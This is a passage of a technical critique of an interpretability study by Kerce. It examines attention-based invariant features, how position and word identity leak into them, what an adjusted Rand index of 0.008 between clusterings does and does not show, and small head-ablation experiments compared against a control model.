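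The readings may well change for rare words. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* cites a finding that they copy rare tokens less reliably, although they follow the same rule for every token.

### The 5-feature and 455-feature versions

For analysis by hand, Kerce reduces the description to five numbers. Two are $k^*$ and the final probability of the predicted token, which are 3 and 0.65 in the example. The "anchor mass" adds up the peak attention of two heads in the last layer that attend to syntactic anchors, and the "entity mass" does the same for two heads that attend to mentions of entities. The last feature is the context span, the average distance that attention reaches back in the final layer:

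$$\text{span} = \frac{\sum_h\sum_{t_k<t_q}\tilde A_h[t_q,t_k]\,(t_q-t_k)}{\sum_h\sum_{t_k<t_q}\tilde A_h[t_q,t_k]}$$

A head with the attention row in the example would have a span of 3.75 tokens.

Kerce chose the anchor and entity heads from their attention patterns in this one trained model, so using these two features in another model requires repeating that analysis. The entity mass also depends partly on the words, because an entity head has less to attend to in a text that mentions no entities.

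The larger version keeps each head's five highest attention values, in descending order, where the 163-feature version keeps only the peak. This helps to distinguish a head that splits its attention between two positions from one that gives half to one position and scatters the rest, though the entropy already separates many such cases. The two sets of peaks grow from 36 slots each to 180. With the trajectory, stability and entropy features, plus four features for attention distance, that makes

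$$17 + 2 + 180 + 180 + 72 + 4 = 455$$

### How position gets in

The maximum and the entropy both literally satisfy the second rule, because shuffling the earlier positions changes neither. But both depend on the number of earlier positions, which is the position of the prediction.

The entropy of attention weights over $n$ positions is at most $\log n$, which is 2.3 for 10 positions and 6.2 for 500. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) shows that the entropy of softmax attention approaches this maximum as the text gets longer, provided the match scores stay within fixed bounds. Each added token also takes some weight from all the others, so the largest weights shrink.

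For example, take a head with its gate fully open whose match score for one token is 3 higher than for every other token. Leaving aside the attention that the current position gives to itself, Kerce's formulas give:

| Earlier positions | Peak | Entropy | Entropy after Kerce's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 6.14 | 0 |

The head has exactly the same preference in all three rows. With 182 or more earlier positions, its peak is below 0.1 and the cut-off sets its entropy to 0. A head that attends to a single token also has an entropy of 0, so the entropy doesn't distinguish the most spread-out attention in the table from the sharpest attention possible, but the peak does.

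One measurement suggests that a trained model can't be relied on to adjust its scores to compensate for length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a 345-million-parameter model the same tokens with different amounts of context. The attention entropy at those tokens changed by an average of 0.71 nats when the context grew from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, by 1.66 when it grew to 32,000 and by 2.64 when it grew to 64,000. Each doubling of the context raises the maximum possible entropy by 0.69 nats. These contexts were longer than any the model had seen in training, which may have made the changes larger, and Kerce's sequences have only 512 tokens. The size of the effect also depends on the architecture, and the largest change was 0.20 nats in a model that attends to only a few selected blocks of text.

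Dividing the entropy by $\log n$ would help only partly. Evenly spread attention would get the same value at every position, but the value for a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens would fall from 0.30 with 10 earlier positions to 0.11 with 500. Comparing only predictions made from similar positions would be safer. Training a classifier to guess the position from the 163 features would be a simple way to measure how much they reveal about it.

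The context span depends even more directly on position. If attention is spread evenly, the span is 5.5 tokens with 10 earlier positions and 250.5 with 500. Kerce acknowledges that the four attention-distance features partly break permutation invariance and makes them an optional addition to the 163 features. The five-feature summary still includes one of them, and the 455-feature version includes all four.

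### How the layer becomes a category

Kerce stores $k^*$ as one number to preserve the order of the layers, but the attention features largely undo this by encoding $k^*$ almost as a category, which the third rule was meant to prevent. A prediction that settles at layer 1 has its stable-layer values in the slots for layer 1 and zeros everywhere else, and one that settles at layer 2 fills a different set of slots.

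A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that predictions are spread evenly over the six possible values of $k^*$ and differ in nothing else. Every head has the same peak and entropy at every layer, and every prediction is correct, with the same probability and margin once it has settled. Rescale each feature to the same variance, as Kerce does before clustering the 455-feature version. The squared distance between two predictions is then:

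| Source of the distance | Layer 1 to layer 2 | Layer 1 to layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-layer attention slots | 172.8 | 172.8 |
| $k^*$ and $\kappa$ | 0.7 | 11.0 |
| Probabilities and margins | 9.0 | 40.4 |
| Total | 182.5 | 224.2 |

After taking square roots, layer 5 is only 11% further from layer 1 than layer 2 is, whereas with $k^*$ alone it would be four times as far. Real attention values vary, which would make this result less clear, but the slots make up such a large share of the features that they probably still dominate.

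Kerce clustered 50,453 tokens with the 455-feature version and got 555 clusters. In most of them, nearly all the tokens had the same $k^*$. Kerce describes this as clean separation by depth, but the slots would tend to produce the same result even if depth had no special importance in the model.

Recording the peak and entropy of all 36 heads for every prediction would be a simple way to avoid the problem. It would take 91 features instead of the 163 Kerce uses, and still include the values at both the stable and the final layer.

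By the formula, $k^*$ can't exceed 5, because the last layer always agrees with itself. Yet Kerce reports clusters at depth 6, a value reserved for predictions that never stabilise, and these include the largest cluster, with 4,953 tokens. The code may compare each layer with the true next token when that is available, as the definition of $\kappa$ does. Depth 6 would then mean that the model's final prediction was wrong. But only 26% of predictions in Kerce's main model settled at depths 5 and 6 combined, so the model would have to be right at least 74% of the time, which is high for such a small model. Perhaps the code counts the embedding as an extra layer instead. The explanation matters because Kerce describes depth-6 tokens as the ones that need the model's full depth, and some of them may be mistakes.

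### How words get in

The features could also reveal words indirectly if some words regularly settle earlier than others, and there is good evidence that they do. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow the predicted token through Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Predicted determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. The pattern was similar when the team recorded the last time a token reached the top rank, which is closer to Kerce's definition.

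"The" may seem to settle early even if the model doesn't compute it quickly, because a layer with little information may predict it by default and happen to be right. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Nearly 80% of those early predictions later changed. A low $k^*$ may therefore reflect how common a word is more than how the model arrived at it. To check whether the tuned lens caused the bias, Gupta and colleagues trained one that received updates for the most frequent token 1,000 times less often. That token still dominated the early predictions.

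Depth seems to reflect more than the word. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the layer at which the whole probability distribution comes close to the final one, and they show the result for one answer by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while the answer "13" settled in a late layer. When "13" came up again later in the text, it settled in an earlier layer. The same token had different depths in different contexts, as the context test requires, although this is a single example.

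How well $k^*$ separates predictions also depends on the model and its training, because $k^*$ carries less information when most predictions settle near the last layer. In Kerce's main model, 26% of predictions settled at layer 0 or 1, compared with 5% in a control model trained only on its final prediction. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the same definition with the logit lens to six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B.

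Because $k^*$ depends only on which token ranks first, it can also jump when two candidates are close. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the final MLP of GPT-2 small. In one group of 77,950 tokens, this MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. In these cases, about 14% of the group, $k^*$ would be the last layer, no matter how early the rest of the prediction had formed.

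As evidence that the features don't simply track vocabulary, Kerce reports that their clusters barely agree with clusters of raw activations (adjusted Rand index 0.008). Holding the predicted word fixed would be a more direct check. If predictions of "the" still fell into different groups by grammatical role, and the same groups also contained predictions of "a" in those roles, word frequency would be a much less likely explanation for the grouping.

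## Comparing the invariant features with clusters of raw activations

The adjusted Rand index between the feature clusters and clusters of raw activations from layer 5, the model's last layer, is 0.008. Kerce takes this as confirmation that the features capture computation rather than vocabulary. That conclusion is too strong, because many groupings unrelated to computation would get the same score.

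### How the adjusted Rand index works

The index compares two groupings by looking at pairs of items. Let $N$ be the number of possible pairs, $P$ the number that the first grouping puts in the same cluster, $Q$ the number that the second puts in the same cluster, and $T$ the number that both do. If we shuffled the items at random but kept all cluster sizes fixed, $T$ would be $PQ/N$ on average. The index measures how far $T$ exceeds that value:

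$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - PQ/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - PQ/N}$$

The adjusted Rand index subtracts $PQ/N$ because the older Rand index, the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, can be high by chance. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example with 29 items and randomly chosen counts, where the Rand index is 0.677 and the adjusted index is −0.014.

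Suppose we have 100 predictions that involve two words, and the model processes each word in two ways equally often:

| | Processing type A | Processing type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| "run" | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

One grouping sorts the predictions by word and the other by processing type. A cell of 25 contains 300 pairs, so $T = 4 \times 300 = 1{,}200$. A cluster of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, so $P = Q = 2{,}450$. There are 4,950 pairs in total, and chance would give $2{,}450^2/4{,}950 = 1{,}212.6$ shared pairs. The index is therefore

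$$\frac{1{,}200 - 1{,}212.6}{2{,}450 - 1{,}212.6} \approx -0.01$$

It is slightly negative because a random shuffle rarely splits the words this evenly.

A value near 0 can occur even when there is a modest association. If "cat" had 30 predictions of type A and 20 of type B, and "run" had the reverse, the index would be only 0.03. If the split were 40 and 10 instead, it would be 0.35. For two equal clusters in each grouping and a large sample, 0.008 means that about 54.5% of the items match, compared with 50% by chance.

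### Kerce's clusters

Kerce's chart of the raw activations shows five clusters, each dominated by one type of word, such as punctuation, function words or verbs. Some of the first round of clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also matched word classes. According to Kerce, the feature clusters instead separate predictions by whether they settle early or late, and by whether attention to entities is high or low. The same word can appear in several feature clusters.

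Kerce also compared the main model with the control that learned only from its final prediction. Both models read the same text, and Kerce extracted the 163 features for 10,000 predictions. These are the layers at which the predictions settled:

| Layer | Main model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 26% | 5% |
| 2–4 | 48% | 53% |
| 5–6 | 26% | 42% |

Kerce argues that features that only captured surface patterns would look similar in both models. But if the main model settled every "the" at layer 0 and the control settled every one at layer 4, the two distributions would differ even though the word alone determined the depth in each model.

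A difference like this is likely anyway, because the training loss rewards early correct predictions only in the main model. Part of the gap may also come from how Kerce reads the layers. The control's early layers were not trained to produce activations that the output matrix can decode, so some of its predictions may form earlier than they appear to. Fitting a tuned lens to the control would show how large this effect is.

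The last row is also hard to interpret, because depth 6 may mark wrong predictions instead of late ones. The main model's distribution has a second peak at the maximum depth, which could consist of errors. The control's 42% could likewise reflect lower accuracy. Reporting accuracy at each depth would show whether errors explain these results.

Kerce then sorted each model's predictions into 10 clusters with k-means and read 15 varied samples from each. In the main model, one cluster held section headers and tutorial introductions, where predictions settled early. Another held pronoun antecedents and other coreference cases, where entity attention was high and predictions settled late. A third held conjunctions and relative pronouns, which are small, fixed sets of words, so this cluster could reflect the words themselves rather than the computation. Kerce found the control's clusters more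 uniform but gives no score for how distinct they were in either model.

To get the 555 clusters, Kerce compressed the 455-feature version to 30 dimensions, which kept 73.9% of the variance, and ran HDBSCAN. This algorithm groups points that lie close together and leaves the rest unclustered. The clusters covered only 46% of the 50,453 tokens. Kerce calls the other 27,222 tokens transitional, but reports no test of whether they lie between clusters or don't fit any.

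The largest cluster had 4,953 tokens, about a fifth of those assigned, and Kerce suggests it may be a catch-all. Some of the smaller clusters mix unrelated words. One that Kerce labels "connectors" includes "But", "South" and "here", and another includes both "sees" and "safe". We would expect features that track computation to mix words in this way, but a random grouping would also do so.

### What the score of 0.008 shows

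The score of about 0 shows that the feature clusters differ from the raw clusters, but not that they reflect anything the model computes. Assigning predictions to clusters at random would also score about 0 against the raw clusters, as would grouping them by whether their position in the text is odd or even.

An index near 0 doesn't rule out vocabulary either. Suppose the 100 predictions involve "cat", "elephant", "run" and "investigate", with 25 predictions each. One grouping separates nouns from verbs and the other separates short words from long ones. The counts are the same as in the table above, so the index is again −0.01, yet both groupings depend only on the word. If the raw clusters follow part of speech, the feature clusters could follow some other property of words and still score near 0.

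The index also depends on the number of clusters. Kerce doesn't state how many predictions or raw clusters went into the comparison, or which set of feature clusters it used. Suppose there were five equal raw clusters, one per word type, and 555 equal feature clusters that each contained a single word type. A prediction's feature cluster would then determine its word type, but the index would be only 0.014. With 10 such feature clusters, the index would be 0.62. We could therefore learn something from a score of 0.008 if the comparison used 10 feature clusters, but very little if it used 555.

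Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, explain why this happens. The adjusted Rand index is the harmonic mean of two one-way scores, and a harmonic mean is low if either part is low. If $Q$ counts the pairs that share a feature cluster and $P$ those that share a raw cluster, the two scores are

$$\frac{T - PQ/N}{Q - PQ/N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{T - PQ/N}{P - PQ/N}$$

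The first measures how reliably predictions in the same feature cluster also share a raw cluster, and the second measures the reverse. In the example with 555 clusters, the scores are 1 and 0.007. Kerce's result would have been much easier to interpret if both scores had been published.

Warrens and van der Hoef also show that large clusters dominate the index, because the number of pairs in a cluster grows with the square of its size. Kerce's cluster of 4,953 tokens contains about 98 times as many pairs as a cluster of 500. If the comparison used the 555 clusters and treated the unassigned tokens as one more, that extra cluster would contain 30 times as many pairs as the largest real one, and the score would mostly depend on tokens that Kerce's method failed to group.

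The correction for chance is also open to question because it assumes fixed cluster sizes, while k-means fixes only the number of clusters. Gates and Ahn (2017) make this point in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* and show that other assumptions about what counts as random can change which groupings look most similar. Other assumptions might also change the sign of a value as close to 0 as 0.008.

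### The raw activations in the comparison

Kerce says the raw activations have 768 dimensions, but the model's width is 384. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and neither does a companion paper, *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), whose models are 512 or 516 dimensions wide.

At least two explanations are possible. The vectors may contain the token stream and the context stream side by side, since 768 is twice 384. Half of each vector would then be the fixed embedding of the current word, which would make clusters of similar words very likely. But 768 is also the width of GPT-2 small, and Kerce uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the activations may come from that model. The comparison would then be between features from one model and activations from another.

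Even if 768 is a misprint, this model's activations may cluster by vocabulary more than most models' do, since Kerce froze the token stream to keep word identity intact through all the layers. In the companion paper, the heads also copy content only from the token stream, so if that stream is frozen, they can copy only transformed word embeddings. But Kerce's own equations let heads copy from the full sum, which would make the model closer to an ordinary transformer.

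Results from an ordinary model suggest that activations depend less on word identity in the last layers. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B's activations at the final nouns of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's nearest neighbours came from the same noun. By the final layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% in samples with many different nouns, still far above chance. Kerce's raw clusters come from the last layer, where an ordinary transformer's clusters would probably depend less on the word. We don't know how well the invariant features would match such clusters.

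### How control tasks separate words from structure

Researchers who train probes have a similar problem, because a probe can appear to detect grammar when it has only memorised words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this with a control task in which each word gets a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

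They tested the method on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network is much better at memorising words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar.

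The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have given higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to read from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is memorisation, so we learn little from it about how a probe handles words with several roles. This is a reasonable criticism of selectivity as an overall measure, but memorisation is what we need to rule out for Kerce's features.

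### A stronger comparison

Kerce could directly test how closely each set of clusters follows the words themselves by reporting how often two predictions that involve the same word share a cluster, corrected for chance. This rate should be high for the raw clusters and low for the feature clusters. The test should cover both the word being read and the word being predicted, since the clusters could depend on either.

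Pairs of words also need checking, because some of Kerce's earliest-settling clusters contain common phrases like "to find". A pair of words might identify such a cluster when a single word may not. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) extended control tasks to two- and three-token sequences by giving each sequence its own random label.

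The sample should also contain similar numbers of each word. Osman and colleagues first found that activations for nouns varied in more dimensions than activations for prepositions. When they restricted both classes to 25 words with 400 occurrences each, the order reversed. Kerce's clusters could also look different in a balanced sample, because the most common words would no longer account for most of the pairs.

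Random clusters would also agree little with words, so the feature clusters need to agree with something else that we care about. For example, we could label each prediction by whether its answer has to be copied from earlier text. To check that any agreement with these labels goes beyond vocabulary, we could shuffle the cluster assignments among predictions of the same word. This keeps every link between clusters and words but breaks the link with context. If the agreement does go beyond vocabulary, the real clusters should match the labels better than the shuffled ones.

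*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of shuffle to control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. All 50 main probes beat controls trained on labels shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

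If Kerce checked whether the feature clusters separate the grammatical roles of a single word, the raw activations should be tested the same way, since clustering them in Qwen already produced several groups for "in". A fairer test would first subtract each word's average activation, so that the word's identity no longer dominates the distances. If the raw activations then matched the grammatical roles as well as the 163 features did, the features would have no clear advantage on this test.

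Kerce does not report how well repeated clustering runs agree, so it is unclear whether the clusters are stable enough to compare. If two runs of the feature clustering agreed at only 0.05, a score of 0.008 against anything else would mean little. The depth results also come from a single comparison of two trained models. The gap between 26% and 5% is large, but repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much it varies.

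The whole comparison should then be repeated on an ordinary transformer. Kerce notes that the logit lens can supply the layer-by-layer predictions, and the gates could be set to 1. Kerce and Fox have a suitable small model, a single-stream version that works like a standard transformer. Its validation loss was 2.58, against 2.66 for the version with a frozen token stream, so the two perform similarly.

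An untrained transformer would also be a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs often got similar interpretability scores on trained models and on models with random weights. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so if its feature clusters also scored about 0 against its raw clusters, a low score would not be evidence of learned computation.

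The best test would use a model whose algorithm is known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) labels the role of each component in 84 of them. In one, an MLP in the first layer marks each "x" in the input, and an attention head in the second layer uses those marks to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". We could check whether feature clusters match these steps.

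These models aren't ideal for Kerce's features, though. Each one runs a single algorithm, so it may not have several kinds of processing to separate. And 120 of the 163 labelled components are MLPs, while most of Kerce's features describe attention.

An artificial language could use every word in every function. Houghton and colleagues built one with 60 word forms and four classes, in which every form occurs 24 times in every class, so word and class are independent, as in the table of "cat" and "run". They trained small networks without attention on it, but a transformer trained on similar data would allow a clear test of whether the features follow the class or the word.

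Their results also suggest that complete independence from vocabulary may be the wrong goal. In some versions of the language, no combination of word and class had a special effect on the next token. Nonlinear networks still formed a small component specific to such combinations in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. If a model processes a class somewhat differently for different words, an accurate description of its computation will depend partly on the word.

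## Ablation tests of the invariant features

To test whether different attention heads have different functions, Kerce removed pairs of heads from the small transformer used to develop the 163 features. This changed predictions more than it did in a control model, and Kerce concludes that the transformer has separate modules that researchers can control one at a time. But the experiments are small, and they test the heads more than the features.

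### Why removing a head may change little

When a researcher removes one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 did more to promote the answer. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when the output of the layer promoting that answer was replaced. At the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

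Ablation can be misleading when other heads compensate for the ones removed, as in GPT-2 small's copying circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, and that removing the three main name mover heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Compensation can be even stronger in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing five induction heads cut various models' ability to predict repeated text by between 3.6% and 63.7%, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large.

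Some compensation happens even after the last layer, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found. Before computing its scores, a model divides the final activation by a factor $S$ that grows with the activation's length. Removing a head often shortens the activation, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If the right token has a score of $z$, and the head directly contributed $D$ of it, the score changes by

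$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

Suppose $z$ is 15, $D$ is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.21, so the normalisation makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found that setting a head's output to zero can raise the correct token's score even when the head had supported that token.

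Newer work suggests that much of the compensation is already present before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened the signal in one or two neurons that carry a true-or-false judgement, and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the answer. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. Weakening the signal therefore also weakened the contributions opposing it, without any backup having to switch on. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without any ablation. In five of seven model families, layers tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written.

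A researcher can test whether compensation explains a small ablation effect by removing the head again while holding the later components at their original values. If the damage is now much larger, those components had been compensating. Kerce did not run this test.

### The model and its control

Besides the frozen token stream $x_t$, Kerce's model has a context stream $x_e$, which starts at zero and to which every layer writes:

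$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)}, \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)}) + \text{FFN}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)})$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of the two streams. Kerce argues that freezing the token stream removes a channel that the model could otherwise use for backup computations. But adding the two equations gives

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)}) + \text{FFN}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)})$$

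which is how an ordinary transformer updates its residual stream. If every component reads only the sum, as Kerce's equations say, the split makes no difference to what the model computes. The context stream could even cancel the frozen embedding.

The split matters if heads copy content only from the token stream, as they do in Kerce and Fox's Dual-Stream Transformer. Removing that model's token stream raised its validation loss by 36%, compared with 9.5% for the context stream. But in the version they tested, attention also wrote to the token stream, so the 36% includes the effect of removing everything the heads had copied there.

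Each head in Kerce's model computes its gate from its query $Q_h$:

$$g_h = \sigma(Q_h W_h^G + b_h^G), \qquad y_h = g_h \odot (A_h V_h)$$

The product $A_h V_h$ is the head's usual output.

The last ingredient is per-layer supervision, which applies the training loss at every layer and gives the five earlier layers together a quarter of the final layer's weight. Kerce expects this to make each layer contribute something distinct instead of leaving the work to later layers. But it could instead make layers duplicate each other's work, because they all have to predict the same token.

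The control has the same architecture, data and training settings but is trained only on the final layer's loss. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the per-layer loss, not that of the gates or the frozen stream. Kerce also removed heads only from layer 5, the last one. In both models, those heads learn only from the final layer's loss, because earlier layers' predictions don't depend on them. Per-layer supervision can affect them only indirectly, mainly by changing the activations they receive.

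### Effects of removing heads

Kerce set the output of two heads at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The pairs were the entity heads and the anchor heads from the five-feature summary. The capitalisation cases require the model to capitalise a word as it was capitalised in the context, and the gender cases require it to match a pronoun to a person. The Winograd cases contain pronouns that only world knowledge can resolve, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."

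| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Main model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce describes these effects as 5 to 23 times larger than in the control, and attributes the control's small effects to the Hydra effect. But these heads are in the last layer, so only one MLP and the final normalisation come after them and could compensate for the ablation. The other heads in that layer run in parallel, so the ablation can't affect them. The control's effects may instead be small because its heads contribute less to these predictions.

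The heads may not be comparable either. Kerce removed heads with the same numbers from both models, but heads with the same number can do different things in separately trained models. The six heads in a layer form 15 possible pairs. Kerce doesn't report whether the control's entity heads attend to entities.

The gender results suggest that the two models use different heads. In a heatmap of the same experiments, removing the entity heads changes the gender predictions by −0.2% in the main model and −3.3% in the control. Kerce sees this as a sign that functions are entangled in the control. A simpler explanation is that the control handles gender mainly in the entity heads. Removing the pair that matters more for gender in each model has a larger effect in the control (−3.3%) than in the main model (−2.0%).

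The capitalisation result is the largest, but its size is uncertain. The heatmap shows −2.7% for the main model and −0.7% for the control, while the table shows −11.4% and −2.1%, and Kerce doesn't explain the difference. Kerce also calls the 11.4% a loss of accuracy, but with eight cases, accuracy can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Kerce reports no confidence interval for capitalisation or gender, and with so few cases, one or two unusual sentences could account for much of either average.

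The ratio of 23 comes from the Winograd cases, where removing the heads slightly raised the probability of the right answer. The 95% interval is −0.38% to 3.12% for the main model and −0.12% to 0.23% for the control. Both include zero, so the average effect could be zero in either model, and their ratio means little. Kerce suggests that the entity heads interfere with reasoning, but even a real increase wouldn't prove that, given what Rushing and Nanda found about setting heads to zero.

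The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence that the models differ. The effects on individual cases had a standard deviation of 6.32% in the main model and 0.63% in the control. These heads clearly affect individual predictions more in the main model, although the lopsided interval suggests that a few large increases account for part of the spread. Kerce gives no baseline probabilities for these cases. If the control gave the right answers very low probabilities before ablation, its changes would look small for that reason alone.

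Kerce also scaled the attention of the entity heads from 0 to 1.5 times its normal strength. The model's tendency to preserve capitals rose smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. The wider range supports the claim that these heads influence capitalisation more in the main model than in the control. The smoothness is less informative, because scaling any head in the last layer changes the final scores smoothly. Repeating the experiment with all 15 pairs of heads in that layer would show whether the entity pair has an unusual effect.

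Larger effects also don't imply that heads specialise by task. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks to form groups of components that interact little with each other. The resulting circuits were smaller, but the groups were no more specialised by task.

### What the ablations say about the features

Kerce chose the entity and anchor heads from their attention patterns, not from the clusters, so the results would be the same if the clusters were meaningless. Kerce writes that the features predict which tokens are sensitive to ablation, but reports no figures.

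The ablations relate most closely to the entity mass and the anchor mass in the five-feature summary. In the larger vector, eight of the 163 numbers are the final-layer peak and entropy of each entity and anchor head. The ablations show at most that the heads these eight numbers measure can affect the output. They don't test whether the numbers describe what those heads do, and they don't involve the probabilities, the margins or the layer at which a prediction settles.

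Those other features are hard to test by intervention because they summarise the model's behaviour and aren't parts that a researcher can change directly. For example, if we removed every layer after the one at which a prediction settles, the top-ranked token would have to stay the same, because that is how Kerce defines the settling layer.

A more useful test would remove the entity heads for thousands of ordinary predictions and check whether the damage differs between clusters. Some difference is inevitable, since removing a head whose gate is nearly closed can't do much, so the features would have to predict the damage better than the size of the head's output does. If they also predicted which tasks the model would do worse on, that would be evidence that the clusters reflect how the model works.

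### A companion study of separated streams

In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) tested a model whose heads copy only from the frozen token stream and can't mix their outputs. They compared it with a standard transformer and a more restricted model that also splits each MLP by head.

The first measure is how much a head's attention depends on word order. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", the head should connect "it" with the key, even if the box comes first. The position dependence score is the difference between a head's average attention to the correct noun when it comes last and when it comes first. In the last layer, the highest score was 0.276 in the separated model and 0.058 in the standard one.

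Kerce and Fox consider the high score a success because it means position tracking remains visible in identifiable heads. They say position information dissolves by layer 2 in the standard model, but they count one strongly position-dependent head in that model's last two layers. The score also can't show that position information is gone, because a head may carry it without changing its attention to these nouns.

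They then switched off the position-dependent heads and measured how much more attention went to the right noun than to the wrong one. To express the damage, they used Cohen's $d$, which is the change in the average divided by the spread of the values:

| Model | Heads switched off | Cohen's $d$ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated streams | 7 | −0.158 | 1.906 |
| Standard transformer | 3 | −0.298 | 1.811 |
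| More restricted model | 5 | −0.672 | 2.102 |

The abstract compares −0.158 with −0.672 for "entangled baselines", but −0.672 is the figure for the more restricted model, which also has a frozen token stream. The standard transformer's figure is −0.298, so the advantage over it is much smaller.

The raw scores look worse for the separated model. Its preference for the right noun fell 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, while the more restricted model's fell 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068. The $d$ is small partly because the separated model had little preference to lose. The score measures attention, not whether the models' predictions got worse.

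The separated model's validation loss was about 5% higher than the standard transformer's, so it assigned the true next token about 9% less probability on (geometric) average. Some of this difference may be due to its smaller size, 18.5 million parameters compared with 22.2 million. Freezing the token stream without separating the heads raised the loss by only 1.6%, but Kerce and Fox report that this alone didn't make the heads specialise.

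Both studies acknowledge that their results may not hold for larger models. Kerce notes that larger models might compensate in ways that per-layer supervision doesn't prevent, and that grade-school text is simpler than most language models' training data. Kerce also notes that the study didn't use a standard transformer as a control or compare its results directly with SAEs. Kerce and Fox trained on short children's stories and tested only how models link pronouns to nouns. They point out that harder tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, might benefit from mixing information in ways their design prevents.

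## Clustering predictions by how attention heads respond to changes in the data

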